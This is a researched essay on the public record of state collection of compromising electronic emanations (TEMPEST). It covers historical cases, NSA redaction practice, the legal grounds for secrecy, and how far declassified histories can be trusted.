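# How reliable is the public record on state collection of electronic emanations?

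## Emanation collection and the kinds of evidence about it

Electronic equipment gives off unintended signals. A wire radiates a little radio energy whenever the current in it changes, and moving parts make noise. If such a signal varies with the information inside the machine, engineers call it a compromising emanation. In emanation collection, a spy captures these signals to learn what the machine is processing without breaking a cipher or logging in. The United States gave the study and control of compromising emanations the cover name TEMPEST, and many people now use the word for the attack as well. Academic researchers usually use the term "side channel", which is broader and covers any leak of information through the physical effects of a computation, such as its power use.

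States have collected one another's electronic emanations since at least the early Cold War. Outsiders know about it mainly from partly declassified papers, a few memoirs and some leaks. According to a Congressional Research Service memorandum, which Senator Wyden's office (2026) attached to a public letter, much about TEMPEST remains classified. People deciding how much protection a building needs must therefore judge present-day states from an old and patchy record. These people now include those who guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

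### From a switching relay to a line of text

The earliest American case dates from the Second World War, when the US Army and Navy protected much of their teletypewriter traffic with one-time tape, a paper tape of random characters that a mixing machine combined with the message one character at a time. Mathematics cannot recover the message if the operators keep the tape secret and never reuse it. In 1943, one of these mixers, the Bell Telephone 131-B2, was running in a Bell laboratory when a researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the machine stepped. On examining the spikes, he found he could read the message from them. This account comes from *TEMPEST*, an article that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and code protection, printed for its own staff in 1972.

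A teletypewriter represents each character by five on-off elements, and the equipment attached to the 131-B2 used one relay (an electrically driven switch) for each element. When a relay moves, it changes the current abruptly, which sends out a short burst of radio energy. The Crypto Museum's *TEMPEST*, a page in an online collection on cipher machines, explains that the five relays did not move at the same instant. The bursts therefore appeared as separate spikes, which could give away the letter.

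Suppose for simplicity that a relay makes a burst for "on" and none for "off". In the standard teletype code, A is on-on-off-off-off and E is on-off-off-off-off. Bursts in only the first two time slots then mean A, and a burst in only the first slot means E. Each character has five slots, so the code has 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns.

A machine leaks information as long as its signal differs measurably from one character to another. By 1955 engineers had modified some teletypewriters so that all the relays moved together and each character produced a single spike. The spike's size still varied by character, however, and analysts continued to read the signal quickly. The engineers then tried a "balanced" ten-wire system meant to make every character radiate identically, but they could not keep it in balance.

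An eavesdropper at a distance works backwards through the same chain. He picks up the signal with an antenna, a probe on a cable or a microphone, and records it. He works out the machine's timing to tell where one character ends and the next begins, sorts the pulses into groups that look alike, and matches the groups to characters. Knowing the model of machine helps a great deal because the model determines the code, and the Congressional Research Service memorandum treats such knowledge as close to a requirement. Where noise has spoiled a character, he can usually infer it from the surrounding words. The last step is different for a screen. An old cathode-ray monitor drew its picture line by line, and a receiver that sweeps at the same rate can redraw it.

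The Crypto Museum lists seven routes by which emanations escape: radio waves, currents induced in nearby wires, magnetic fields, fluctuations on the power line, sound, ground vibration and light. The NSA article reports that a sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone was usually enough to ruin a sound recording, yet an ordinary bug planted in the same room to overhear conversation could pick up a cipher machine well enough for analysts to exploit it. Modern equipment has far fewer clattering parts, but *Tempest / Data Security*, from the engineers' association IEEE, points out that every switching transistor and every transfer on a data bus produces a field that travels beyond the case.

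### Three ways to collect

In passive collection, the spy only listens. Bell's engineers gave the classic demonstration on Varick Street in New York, from a building across the road from an Army cipher centre, about 80 feet away. They recorded for about an hour, and three or four hours later had produced roughly 75 percent of the text the centre had been processing. A passive collector leaves nothing in the target's building for a search team to find, but must work with whatever signal reaches him, however faint.

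An implant, a device secretly placed in or near the target's equipment, removes that difficulty but can be discovered. The best-documented example is the Soviet bug in IBM Selectric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow, which NSA took apart in 1984 in a project called GUNMAN. *Learning from the Enemy*, Maneki's official NSA history of 2012, describes how it worked. A Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to select each character, and six metal arms set the ball's position. The Soviets gave the machine a usable emanation by replacing these arms with non-magnetic ones that had a strong magnet in the tip. Each character moved its own combination of arms, and sensors in a hollowed-out metal bar picked up the resulting changes in the magnetic field. The electronics reduced each character to four bits, stored eight characters, and sent them out in a radio burst too short for the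 embassy's older detection equipment to register. Four bits allow only sixteen values, fewer than the letters of the alphabet, which is presumably part of the reason NSA's analysts had to use probability to work out which characters the typist had struck.

The third method is illumination. The collector aims a radio beam at a retro-reflector, an implant with little or no power of its own, which alters the beam so that the reflection carries information. The standard example is the Great Seal bug, hidden in a carved wooden seal that Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in 1945. The FBI Laboratory examined it in 1952 and found a silver-plated copper cylinder about an inch across, closed at one end by a thin metal diaphragm, with a nine-inch antenna and no battery or wires. Voices in the room moved the diaphragm, which changed the electrical properties of the cavity behind it, so the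 reflected radio energy varied with the sound. The bug picked up speech rather than signals from a machine, so it was not strictly emanation collection, but the same technique works on a wire that carries data.

A leaked NSA catalogue page, reproduced in *CTX4000* (Schneier, 2014), describes a portable radar unit that operated between 1 and 2 gigahertz and was meant to "illuminate a target system" and recover information from it. The Crypto Museum adds that one retro-reflector described in the leak had a small battery, so it needed a far weaker beam than EASYCHAIR, an earlier family of CIA bugs that drew all their power from the beam.

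The three methods are distinct in principle, but readers cannot always tell from the record which one was used. The NSA code name DROPMIRE is an example. *Code Names for NSA Exploit Tools* (Schneier, 2013) lists it once as passive collection with an antenna and once as collection from laser printers, with an emphatic note that nothing is implanted. The CTX4000 page names DROPMIRE as a use of the radar. A 2007 document, quoted in a *Guardian* report that Dawn reprinted, describes DROPMIRE as "implanted on the Cryptofax at the EU embassy, DC". The name may have covered a family of techniques, or the clerks may have used it loosely.

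### Weakness, enemy and secrecy

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and a threat is an adversary able and willing to exploit it. When Bell reported the spikes from the 131-B2, officers of the Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could use such tiny spikes under field conditions and told the company to prove it, so its engineers went to Varick Street. Their success established that the vulnerability was real and that a skilled team could exploit it from across a road, but not that any German or Japanese team was doing so. The released text of the NSA article names no such team.

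The same article describes something closer to evidence of a threat. In 1962, an American officer in Japan found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital carport, about a hundred feet from his cipher centre. The antenna was gone by the next day, and its discovery does not prove that anybody recovered a message.

A government classifies information when it marks it as secret and restricts it to people with authorised access. It declassifies the information when it later lifts that restriction. It redacts a document when it releases the document but blacks out or withholds some passages. For example, the State Department released part of its cable *Microwave RFI Detected at Amembassy Moscow* (1975) in 2017. Readers can learn that the embassy detected a microwave signal in the early sixties and traced its apparent origin, but the location is redacted.

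A known case therefore gives only a lower bound on what a state could do at the time. Because of the disclosure lag, the time between an operation or discovery and its public disclosure, even a full account describes the capability of an earlier decade.

### The cases and where they come from

Public knowledge rests mostly on a handful of cases.

- The 131-B2 leak of 1943. The source is an official article that NSA wrote for insiders almost thirty years later and then released with redactions.
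- The Great Seal bug, which hung in the ambassador's Moscow residence until 1952. The main technical source is the FBI Laboratory's report of that December, a working document by people who had the device on the bench.
- ENGULF and STOCKADE, two operations of the British security service MI5. In ENGULF (1956) it used the recorded sound of Egyptian cipher machines to discover their settings. In STOCKADE (1960 to 1963) it worked with GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to exploit emanations from cipher machine cables at the French embassy in London. Both come from a memoir, *Spycatcher*, by the former MI5 scientist Peter Wright; the dates are those in the Crypto Museum's *Peter Wright*.
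- The microwave beam at the US embassy in Moscow. The sources are diplomatic records, many of them in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Records Detail Diplomatic Efforts to End Microwave Radiation* (2022). The State Department's *Release of Moscow Signal Fact Sheet* (1976) describes directional beams aimed at the upper floors, and concedes that only the Soviet authorities could say definitively what they were for. The embassy's own cable of 1975 calls the newest signal a jamming attempt. That the beams powered or read implants is a guess.
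- The typewriters of Project GUNMAN, sixteen of them, in Moscow and at the Leningrad consulate. Maneki's history draws on interviews with the participants and on NSA's internal reports.
- The NSA tools that came out in 2013, through leaked documents. MacAskill and Borger (2013), in *New NSA Leaks Show how US is Bugging its European Allies*, reported a list of 38 embassies and missions as targets, with methods that ranged from implants to specialised antennas. The catalogue that includes the radar unit followed in December; the ACLU's *NSA's Spy Catalogue* (2013) dates the document itself to 2008.

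### Questions to ask of a source

The FBI wrote its report for State Department security officers who had to find more bugs of the same type. An error would have hampered their search, so its account of how the bugs worked deserves a good deal of trust. The report is not a reliable source on what the Soviets had overheard, because the FBI was in no position to know.

The source's distance from the events matters at least as much. NSA's account of the wartime sceptics includes the phrase "They are alleged to have said something like", and the same article says that after the war most of the people left and the files were dispersed or destroyed. The Varick Street story is probably true in outline, but the 75 percent figure may have passed through several memories. Reporters on GUNMAN were even further from the events. They were right that the typewriters were bugged, but an expert in *Discover*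 magazine said the bug timed the sounds of typing, and an engineer who had helped to reverse-engineer it told Maneki that this was wrong. Distance also leads to simpler mistakes. Anderson's *Breaking the Code*, a book review, dates Wright's explanation of the Great Seal bug to 1949, three years before the Americans found it.

Sources may also have something to gain from their accounts. Wright had a grievance about his pension. NSA's history of GUNMAN also describes how NSA won a stronger reputation in Washington, though Maneki quotes a technician's complaint that everyone "wanted to take credit for the find". Such a motive does not make a statement false, but it is a reason to check the flattering parts first.

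Sources differ in whether a reader can tell that something has been removed. In NSA's 1972 article, the headings "Seismics" and "Flooding" remain above blacked-out text, so a reader knows that material is missing and roughly where. With a leak, the person who took the documents and the editors who printed them both choose what to include, and they don't mark what they leave out. *Der Spiegel* did not say where it got the documents for its December 2013 report on NSA's hacking unit, according to the Associated Press story in Fox News' *German magazine claims NSA hacking unit uses powerful methods to obtain data* (2013).

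The final thing to look for is independent corroboration, which is support from a second source that does not derive from the first. It is rarer than it seems. *Dawn* and the *Guardian* carried the same article, so they count as one source. The British government neither confirmed nor denied what Wright wrote. The National Archives' *The Spycatcher affair* shows that when his side asked about the allegations during the court case in Australia, officials declined to answer because they held that he owed a duty of silence whether the claims were true or false.

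Independent evidence can also contradict a witness. According to Wright, the Americans did not know how the Great Seal bug worked until he solved it for them. But the FBI's report shows that its laboratory had the device operating in 1952, using equipment it already had.

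## What governments still keep secret about emanations, and why

Governments openly acknowledge that machines leak signals. Australia's signals agency, DSD, described the risk in *Emanations and Cabling Security*, a handbook for government offices, and NSA put its own 1972 article on its website in 2007. Governments still keep secret how faint a signal a good receiver can read, at which frequencies and from which equipment, and who has used the technique against whom. A manual for American test laboratories shows which details NSA publishes and which it withholds.

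### A standard with half its text missing

NSA's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), usually called TEMPEST/1-92 after its serial number, sets out how to test equipment for compromising emanations. About half of the text is blacked out in the 172-page copy NSA released in 1999.

Enough of the manual is legible to follow a test. Technicians put the equipment in a test chamber, run a pattern of data through it and monitor the RED signal. RED is the American term for a signal that carries readable secrets (an encrypted signal is BLACK). The technicians tune a receiver across the spectrum, looking for emissions that change in step with the RED signal. They measure the strength of any they find and plot it on a graph beside the permitted limit. They measure radiated fields one metre from the machine. Equipment that meets Level I gives acceptable protection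 by itself. Levels II and III are for equipment that will sit in a protected environment. Buyers might miss the manual's caution that a machine that passes may still radiate compromising emanations beyond one metre.

NSA (1999) left these procedures almost unredacted, including the rule that testers take at least three measurements in each tenfold range of frequency. The instructions for measuring a receiver's bandwidth, which any radio engineer could have written, are also almost unredacted. The technician feeds in a steady tone, lowers its frequency until the output drops by 6 decibels (half the voltage), raises it until the output drops by the same amount, and subtracts the lower frequency from the higher.

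The limits are missing, and so are the highest signalling rates to which the manual applies. A faster signal spreads over a wider range of frequencies, so these rates affect where a tester or a spy should look. In the appendices, NSA (1999) blacked out eight figures showing example signals but left in a remark that real signals may be much harder to recognise. It also removed about fifty lines on working out a screen's signalling rate and blacked out some headings in the table of contents.

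The manual defines "bit density" as the number of 1s in a byte, but the illustration titled "Bit Density Emanation Examples" is blacked out. It probably shows the same flaw as the modified teletypewriters of the 1950s, which emitted a single spike whose size revealed the character, but in a machine that moves eight or more bits at once. If so, NSA was withholding in 1999 an example of a principle it published in 2007.

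### What one request obtained

The public has this copy because of John Young, a New York architect who collected cryptography documents for his website, Cryptome. In May 1998 he asked NSA for 22 TEMPEST documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Seventeen months later he received parts of two, the test manual and a twelve-page regulation on technical security. McCullagh (1999), in *TEMPEST Brewing for PC Privacy?*, put the number requested at 24 and quoted NSA's reason for refusing the rest, that disclosure "could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage to the national security".

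Young appealed within days. In *TEMPEST Docs* (Young, 1999), he argued that the public interest outweighed the case for secrecy, because economic espionage and digital intrusion were growing and people needed both a warning and protective standards they could trust. He drew a comparison with encryption. John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told McCullagh that NSA was stalling, as it usually did.

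The decision took fourteen months. Black (2000), who heard appeals for NSA, released three documents in full and five in part, and withheld two. This was a real gain, but smaller than the count suggests, because two of the three complete documents are nearly identical specifications for shielded rooms, and one of the five partial ones is a glossary that duplicates part of another. In NSA's *NACSEM 5112* (1975), a partial release, nearly all the passages classified Secret are blacked out, although Cryptome recovered some words by studying the paper copy closely. Black's letter gives the outcome for these ten documents, but not for about ten others on Young's list.

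All three complete documents were marked "For Official Use Only", which restricts handling but is not a classification. NSA had told Young that most of what he wanted was Secret, but that cannot have been why it refused to release these three. NSA therefore first withheld more than the danger it had described could justify.

Later requests moved no faster. In 2006 Young asked for 93 documents from the committee that sets security rules for national security systems. By April 2014 NSA had supplied five of them, totaling 197 pages, and expected to send about 2,100 more pages. The fifth, NSA's *NONSTOP Evaluation Standard* (2014), was written in 2002. NONSTOP is another cover name in the same field, and its definition is classified.

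### The legal grounds

American presidents set the rules for classification by executive order. Black cited three categories from Executive Order 12958: intelligence and cryptology, scientific and technological matters, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Executive Order 13526 replaced that order at the end of 2009. It declassifies most records automatically after 25 years but lets agencies exempt some, including, under section 3.3(b)(3), information whose release would impair American cryptologic systems or activities. NSA invoked that exemption for the NONSTOP standard when the document was only twelve years old.

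The same exemption can cover much older material. In 2015, an interagency appeals panel cited it as one of the grounds for withholding parts of Boak's *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1973), a set of lectures, though the panel released passages that NSA had withheld in 2008. NSA (2014) went further in an internal guide to classifying signals intelligence from 1945 to 1967. It set a term of 75 years for details of sources and methods, such as the time of an intercept or the number of messages decrypted for a given target, so a detail from 1967 would stay secret until 2042.

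Public Law 86-36, the National Security Agency Act of 1959, is blunter. Under its section 6, no law can require NSA to disclose its organisation, personnel, functions or activities, and NSA does not have to show that disclosure would do harm. This probably explains why NSA withheld nearly all of the test manual's appendix on automated testing, even though its pages are marked "unclassified". In the NONSTOP standard, NSA printed the legal grounds beside the redactions, and for many it cited only the 1959 act. A redaction is therefore poor evidence that the hidden text would help a spy, and anyone who judges states' capabilities by the amount of redaction will overestimate them.

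British departments must normally hand records chosen for preservation to the National Archives after 20 years (formerly 30). Section 3(4) of the Public Records Act 1958 lets them keep a record longer if a minister approves and they need it for administrative purposes or have some "other special reason". The Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not apply to MI5 or GCHQ. Section 23 of that Act also exempts information held by other departments if it came from those agencies or relates to them, and the departments can withhold it without weighing the public interest.

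Section 23 also removes the duty to say whether the information exists, if the answer would itself reveal something. Officials call this "neither confirm nor deny", and it works only if they apply it consistently. If they denied false stories and stayed silent about true ones, people would take silence as confirmation. This makes historians' work much harder. An American reader of TEMPEST/1-92 can see the titles and page numbers and has a fair idea of what each redaction covers, but there is no redacted official file to compare with the account in Wright's memoir of the British operations ENGULF and STOCKADE.

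### How good the reasons are

The laws allow secrecy but don't show that it is wise. NSA has written down its reasoning in the test manual, which has an appendix on classifying emanation information that includes a section on the rationale. A separate Confidential document gives the technical basis for the limits. Five arguments for secrecy cover most of what is still secret, and some are much better than others.

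A protection limit reveals what the people who set it think a receiver can detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a standard lets a machine radiate 10 microvolts per metre, measured at one metre, and that guards can keep spies 100 metres away. Well away from the source, field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so the signal at 100 metres is about 0.1 microvolts per metre. Whoever chose the limit must have believed that a foreign service could get nothing useful from a signal that faint. NSA builds receivers too, so the limit also hints at what its own receivers can do.

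The calculation is loose, because an outsider doesn't know the assumed distance, the allowance for walls or the safety margin. Even so, a full set of limits across the spectrum would show which frequencies NSA thinks are most useful to spies, and that seems worth protecting. Secrecy protects the limits less well against states than against anyone else. On a web page archived in 2012, NSA described commercial products that it had certified against the 1992 standard. A foreign service that got hold of several such products could measure them and estimate the limits, which would be harder for a university or a private company.

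Testers and eavesdroppers both look for a signal that varies with the data, so a good collection of examples would train either of them. This is a sound reason to black out the figures. But a tester has the RED signal on a second trace for comparison and an eavesdropper does not, so a test procedure is much less useful to an eavesdropper than an attack manual would be. NSA evidently agreed, since it released the procedures. It was less consistent about names. One of the documents it gave Young in 1999 defines TEAPOT, the cover name for the study of emanations that an adversary deliberately provokes, a subject that sounds at least as sensitive as NONSTOP.

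The documents also support the officials' claim that a method can stay useful for decades. NSA was still certifying products against the 1992 standard some twenty years later, and recent drafts on AI security refer to it. The NONSTOP standard of 2002 replaced one from April 1975, evidently NACSEM 5112, which had therefore been in force for 27 years. But this longevity also weakens the officials' argument, because rival states have had the same decades to work out the methods themselves.

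The case for secrecy is stronger for some facts than for others. A receiver's sensitivity depends on physics and changes slowly. Details of how a particular machine leaks go out of date with the machine, and the fifty blacked-out lines about screens in TEMPEST/1-92 are in an appendix on cathode-ray tubes. Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, published an appeal in which a researcher objected that two NSA documents from the early 1960s could no longer do the "exceptionally grave damage" that justifies the highest classification. That objection is hard to answer if a document describes obsolete equipment, but it has less force if the document describes a technique that still works.

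Some of the secrets belong to allies. NSA's guide to the years 1945 to 1967 lists damage to foreign relations as one reason for the 75-year term, and allows Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to see the material. When several states share a secret and each needs the others' consent to publish, the most cautious state can block publication. Outsiders can hardly test this argument, since they cannot see which passages came from an ally. It would explain silence about joint operations, but it does not justify silence about the leak itself, which the Australians described in public.

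Officially admitting to spying on another government harms relations with it. A French government can ignore a retired scientist's story that the British read its embassy's traffic, but it could hardly ignore an official confirmation. The harm lasts while the governments still deal with each other, though it presumably lessens as the people involved retire and die. This is a reason to keep operations and targets secret, but not a test limit or the signalling rate of a monitor.

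The arguments justify secrecy about receiver performance, current techniques and recent operations. They are much weaker for old equipment and general principles, and these are the subjects on which NSA has released information, slowly and usually in response to requests.

### The cost to defenders

Critics reply that foreign services already know most of this, so secrecy mainly keeps it from the people who need protection. In the letter Senator Wyden's office published in March 2026, he and Representative Shontel Brown wrote that the government had neither warned the public nor required makers of phones and computers to build in protection. They added that academic researchers had rediscovered some of the methods, which put those methods within reach of criminals, private investigators and commercial spies.

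They asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, to examine five matters:

- the scale of the threat to government, companies and the public
- how well the government's own countermeasures work
- whether it could release more information without exposing sources and methods
- what it would cost manufacturers to add protection, and whether they could do it
- what policies might help, including a legal requirement on manufacturers

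Only one of the five is about secrecy. A government could keep every number in TEMPEST/1-92 secret and still warn people or order manufacturers to shield their products. Much of what Wyden and Brown complain about is inaction, which declassification alone would not fix.

The attached memorandum from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which writes briefings for members of Congress, is stronger evidence of secrecy because its researchers looked for public policy and found little. A declassified 1981 policy made each agency head responsible for TEMPEST risks, but the researchers could not establish how far it applied or whether anyone had carried it out. They found no public technical specifications for controlling the risk and no uniform policy across the federal government. The Defense and Energy Departments mention TEMPEST in their rules, but CRS could not tell how far either had adopted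 a policy or checked compliance. The federal standard for cryptographic modules mentioned TEMPEST in its 2001 version, but the 2019 version removed the mention.

Some of what CRS missed does exist. ATO Pathways' *TEMPEST Countermeasures* reproduces a Defense Department security rule that cites a "National Policy on Control of Compromising Emanations" of April 2004 and a May 2004 instruction on countermeasures for facilities, both from the committee for national security systems. Another Defense Department rule, in STIG Viewer's *ECTC-1*, requires protection "according to DoD Directive S-5200.19", where the S marks a Secret directive. Congress's own researchers could not tell from public sources whether the government protects itself properly, which is a drawback of secrecy even if the protection is excellent.

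Secrecy also restricts engineers. *TEMPEST Engineering and Hardware Design* (Gabrielson, 1998), a textbook on building protected equipment, had to omit the exact relationship central to the subject because it was classified above the book's level. Companies can get the full test manual only through government work, and only staff who are US citizens with final clearances may read it.

The CRS memorandum also contains the best reply to the critics, which is that ordinary hacking works so well that an attacker seldom needs emanations, "except in the most unique circumstances". Distance, hard walls and the overlapping signals of many machines already give cloud data centres some incidental protection. The equipment for an attack is easy to buy, but CRS found that less is known about the skill an attack requires, or about how well laboratory demonstrations carry over to real targets. On this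 view, the average phone owner is little worse off for not knowing NSA's limits.

That is persuasive for the average phone owner. It is less persuasive for the organisations that would want the missing numbers, those that have made themselves hard to hack, because the memorandum also notes that a foreign service may prefer to collect emanations when it wants to avoid the risk of planting a sensor or malware.

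A determined company can still protect itself without knowing what level of emission NSA considers safe, but at greater expense and with less certainty. Young's appeal secured the full release of the shielded-room specifications and NSA's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (2000), on how to install equipment that handles secrets. A company can build to these documents, but it can't judge when it has done enough, so it has to overbuild or take a chance. Overbuilding is expensive. GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986) found the countermeasures "very costly to implement" even for the armed forces.

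That 1986 study was GAO's last on the subject, and CRS saw no sign in it that GAO had assessed whether the countermeasures worked. On the public record, the new review is still only a request, made in a letter dated 4 March 2026. The Office of Congresswoman Shontel Brown published *Brown, Wyden Urge Federal Watchdog to Investigate an Unmonitored Surveillance Technique* (2026) two days later. Neither document records an answer from GAO.

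## What declassified histories tell and leave out

Much of what outsiders know about the American side comes from three accounts by NSA's own people: the 1972 article, David G. Boak's lectures, and Maneki's history of Project GUNMAN. The writers could draw on papers and colleagues that an outside historian would struggle to reach. But they wrote about defence, so a reader learns much less about collection.

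The article, marked Secret, appeared in *Cryptologic Spectrum*, an internal NSA journal. The released text names no author, but *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (Schneier, 2009) credits it to Jeffrey Friedman. It was written 29 years after Bell's discovery and ten years after the American officer found the antenna in Japan. NSA released it in response to a Freedom of Information request, leaving about three of the five pages readable and blacking out almost everything after the heading "Seismics".

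Boak taught NSA's interns and other employees in 1966. NSA printed his ten lectures, the last of which is on TEMPEST, as a Secret volume and revised it in 1973. A second volume, dated July 1981, consists of short essays for newcomers. Boak had started as a cryptanalyst soon after the war, so he knew the Varick Street story only second-hand, but he took part in much of what he described from the 1950s on. NSA received a request for both volumes in December 2007 and released a redacted copy a year later. The interagency appeals panel released a fuller copy in October 2015.

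Maneki was writing roughly 28 years after NSA took the Moscow typewriters apart, and NSA itself published her history. An author and the agency's reviewers can leave a subject out of a finished history without any sign of the omission. NSA's historians also write for cleared readers. The part of NSA's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* that covers the GUNMAN years was marked Top Secret, and NSA released it only on appeal, in 2011. A notice at the front attributes the conclusions to the author, so even an official history does not necessarily represent the agency's view.

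### One story told twice

Friedman's article and Boak's TEMPEST lecture both contain the Varick Street story, but neither can confirm the other because long passages are nearly identical, including the sceptics' supposed reply to Bell. Boak lectured six years before the article appeared, so Friedman probably worked from his text, though the printed lecture also has additions from as late as November 1972.

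The two accounts are more useful where they differ. Boak told his students that Bell had given NSA some of its wartime records, including memoranda and reports of the conferences that followed the discovery. Friedman's article omits this. The 75 percent figure may therefore come from Bell's papers rather than anyone's memory, and it deserves more trust than the article alone would justify.

The lecture fills in one of the article's redactions. NSA blacked out what Friedman wrote under the heading "Anomalies", but it left Boak's explanation of the same subject legible. When a cipher machine feeds a radio transmitter, the machine's faint emanations, which carry the original message, may leak into the transmitter, which then broadcasts them at full power along with the enciphered text. Or the emanations may slightly change the shape, timing or strength of the enciphered pulses. An eavesdropper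 who records the broadcast can examine the pulses on an oscilloscope and match the irregularities to the original message.

The leak would then travel as far as the radio signal, so an eavesdropper could work at home in a full laboratory with plenty of time, instead of hiding near the building with portable equipment. Boak called the implications profound. But he knew of no proven case in which the effect had endangered real messages, although American listening stations had spent several years collecting samples of their own side's enciphered traffic to look for it.

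Boak said he had described eight ways in which emanations escape, but only six are legible in his lecture: radiation through space, conduction along wires, magnetic fields, fluctuations on the power line, sound, and these anomalies. The article's "Seismics" and "Flooding" (probably illumination) would bring the total to eight. Boak added that there were about half a dozen less important ways, which he did not name.

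### American weaknesses, Soviet attacks

Boak gave many distances at which signals could be read, all for American equipment. NSA's testers could seldom read ordinary teletypewriters and mixers much beyond 200 feet. The worst emitter was the Flexowriter, an automatic typewriter that also punched tape. In field tests it was typically readable at more than 1,000 feet, and at up to 3,200, even amid heavy electrical noise. In Washington, testers drove a van of receivers away from an NSA building full of machines. Most of the signals had faded by the time they reached a petrol station about 600 feet away, but they could still read the Justowriter, a machine similar to the Flexowriter, and estimated that its signal would carry another three blocks.

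The testers put the keyboard of a planned cipher machine, the KL-15, a few feet from a telephone handset and recorded it from another handset about 25 miles away. Each key's sound was recognisable in the recording, even though the telephone system encrypted the call. Boak wrote in his second volume that by 1981 testers could reproduce the contents of a computer screen as they appeared, from hundreds of yards away.

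NSA's tests are excellent evidence that the machines were vulnerable, because its staff measured them directly and had to persuade colleagues who could ask them to repeat the measurements. The tests are weaker evidence of what a foreign service could do, because the testers knew the equipment and could park where they liked.

In 1964 Americans discovered more than 40 Soviet microphones in their Moscow embassy. They also found a large metal grid in the concrete ceiling above the State Department's communications area, with a wire leading off somewhere, and another wire that ended in a mesh of very fine strands. NSA's article and the lecture both raise the question of what the grid and wires were for, but the legible text of neither answers it.

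Both authors also pointed to Soviet standards on radio interference, published in 1954. These were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors or diathermy machines (medical heating equipment), although teletypewriters produced much less interference to begin with. This suggests that Soviet engineers already knew teletypewriters could give away messages. That is plausible, but the stricter limits could also have been meant to protect sensitive radio receivers, which often stand near teletypewriters.

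Overall, Boak estimated that a few American installations, "but very few of them", were probably under attack. He thought that any successes were fragmentary, expensive and usually risky for the attacker. An enemy had cheaper options, such as stealing keys, recruiting insiders or listening to unenciphered messages. He expected attackers to put more effort into emanations as the Americans closed off these routes.

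He based this estimate partly on NSA's experience recovering information from American installations under field conditions. In the second volume he explained that NSA used to assume, as its baseline, that foreign signals intelligence was "at least as good as ours", so his account of Soviet eavesdropping was partly based on American capabilities.

NSA's early protective rules don't show how far away NSA itself could collect emanations. Stations were told to control the ground for 200 feet around a cipher centre because most of them could control no more than that. Boak also called the 50-foot limit that the military adopted in 1958 "somewhat arbitrary."

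The declassified histories contain very few direct statements about American collection. In his account of policy in the early 1960s, Boak mentioned that the signals intelligence (SIGINT) community "had become interested in possibilities for gathering intelligence through TEMPEST exploitation". On the lecture's last page, he predicted that enemies would turn to emanations and added, "Already, our own SIGINT effort is showing a modest trend in that direction." He named no target, method or result, but these two statements establish that the United States was moving into emanation collection by 1973 at the latest, and probably by 1966.

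"Modest" is hard to interpret. Boak worked on protecting communications, and the collectors may not have told him everything. He may also have understated what he knew when speaking to a room of interns. The word could also be relative to a very large collection effort, in which case even a modest trend might have involved many operations.

Boak's job probably explains most of his silence about American collection. He was teaching people to protect American machines and had little reason to discuss foreign ones. Censorship is another possible explanation, but NSA's reviewers left both sentences legible in the Boak volume they released in 2008, so they were not removing every reference to American collection. Some doubt remains because even the 2015 release withholds a passage just after the discussion of anomalies, under the exemption for American cryptologic systems and activities.

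The GUNMAN history has the same slant. Soviet engineers bugged American typewriters, and American engineers worked out how. The story is true, and NSA could tell it without admitting to an operation of its own.

Readers can easily mistake this selection for a measure of which country was ahead. When Schneier linked to the article in January 2009, the first commenter on his blog concluded from it that the Soviet Union was "way ahead" of the United States in exploiting emanations. The article can't support that conclusion, because it describes Soviet attacks on Americans and its legible text has nothing about American attacks on anyone else.

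### What the second review restored

Schneier (2015) pointed out in *NSA Lectures on Communications Security from 1973* that the file with the new release of Boak's lectures also includes the old release, so anyone can see what NSA had withheld seven years earlier. Much of the withheld material was embarrassing or already public.

In 2008 NSA removed "Moscow" and "Iron Curtain" from a page about shielded rooms for embassies, along with most references to the State Department. The letters OGA, which usually stand for "other government agency", appear in the margin, so NSA may have made these cuts for the State Department. It also removed the paragraph about the microphones and the metal grid, although it had already released the same paragraph in Friedman's article. The panel restored this paragraph in 2015. Four pages later in his lecture, Boak listed the places where Americans had found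 microphones able to pick up cipher machines. The panel does not seem to have restored those names, but Friedman's article gives them as Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow.

Pages 71 to 87 of the 2008 copy are blank. The restored text there includes a list of lost cipher material. A mob in Taiwan broke into the embassy and threw a hundred cipher rotors out of the window. A man in Hong Kong bought fish and chips wrapped in a page of an American code. The Viet Cong used sheets from a one-time pad as trail markers. Elsewhere, the panel restored a passage saying that an American cipher called ALLEGRO had "collapsed utterly" once analysts had enough real traffic to attack. It also restored Boak's belief that the Soviet Union had more people in signals intelligence than the United States and Britain together.

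The panel restored less text in the second volume, but that text is more relevant. In the 2008 Boak text, the essay headed "Postscript" is a single sentence beginning "Or so it often seems", without the text it refers to. The missing text gave Boak's opinion that NSA had little expertise in computer security and was really "expert in computer insecurity". The panel also restored figures for the TEMPEST effort around 1981, which involved about 250 people and between three and five million dollars a year for research and development across NSA and the armed services.

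In the most important restored passage, Boak wrote that by about 1971 NSA's "essential ignorance about hostile SIGINT operations against us" was becoming an embarrassment. NSA knew the Soviet collection effort was huge and worldwide, but it had little firm information about what the Soviets wanted or how much they got. It had put only a few man-years of sporadic work into the question, and now created a whole division to study the threat.

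Given that admission, Boak's statement in the first volume that very few installations were under attack looks less like a counter-intelligence finding and more like an informed guess by people who had tested their own machines thoroughly but knew little about their opponents. The true number could have been higher or lower.

The rest of the new material adds detail without changing the outline of what was known about emanations. Rijmenants (2009), in an update to a blog post on the lectures, noted that the later release had much more about various cipher systems. Cryptosmith's *NSA re-releases Boak's Lectures* (2015) remarked that cryptographic techniques Boak's volume treated as Secret are now prominent in commercial products. The panel restored no account of an American operation against foreign emanations, and the two sentences about American collection had been readable since 2008. The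 second review showed that NSA had withheld more than it needed to, but it did not uncover a hidden history of collection. The passages still missing could contain part of one.

### Wrong dates

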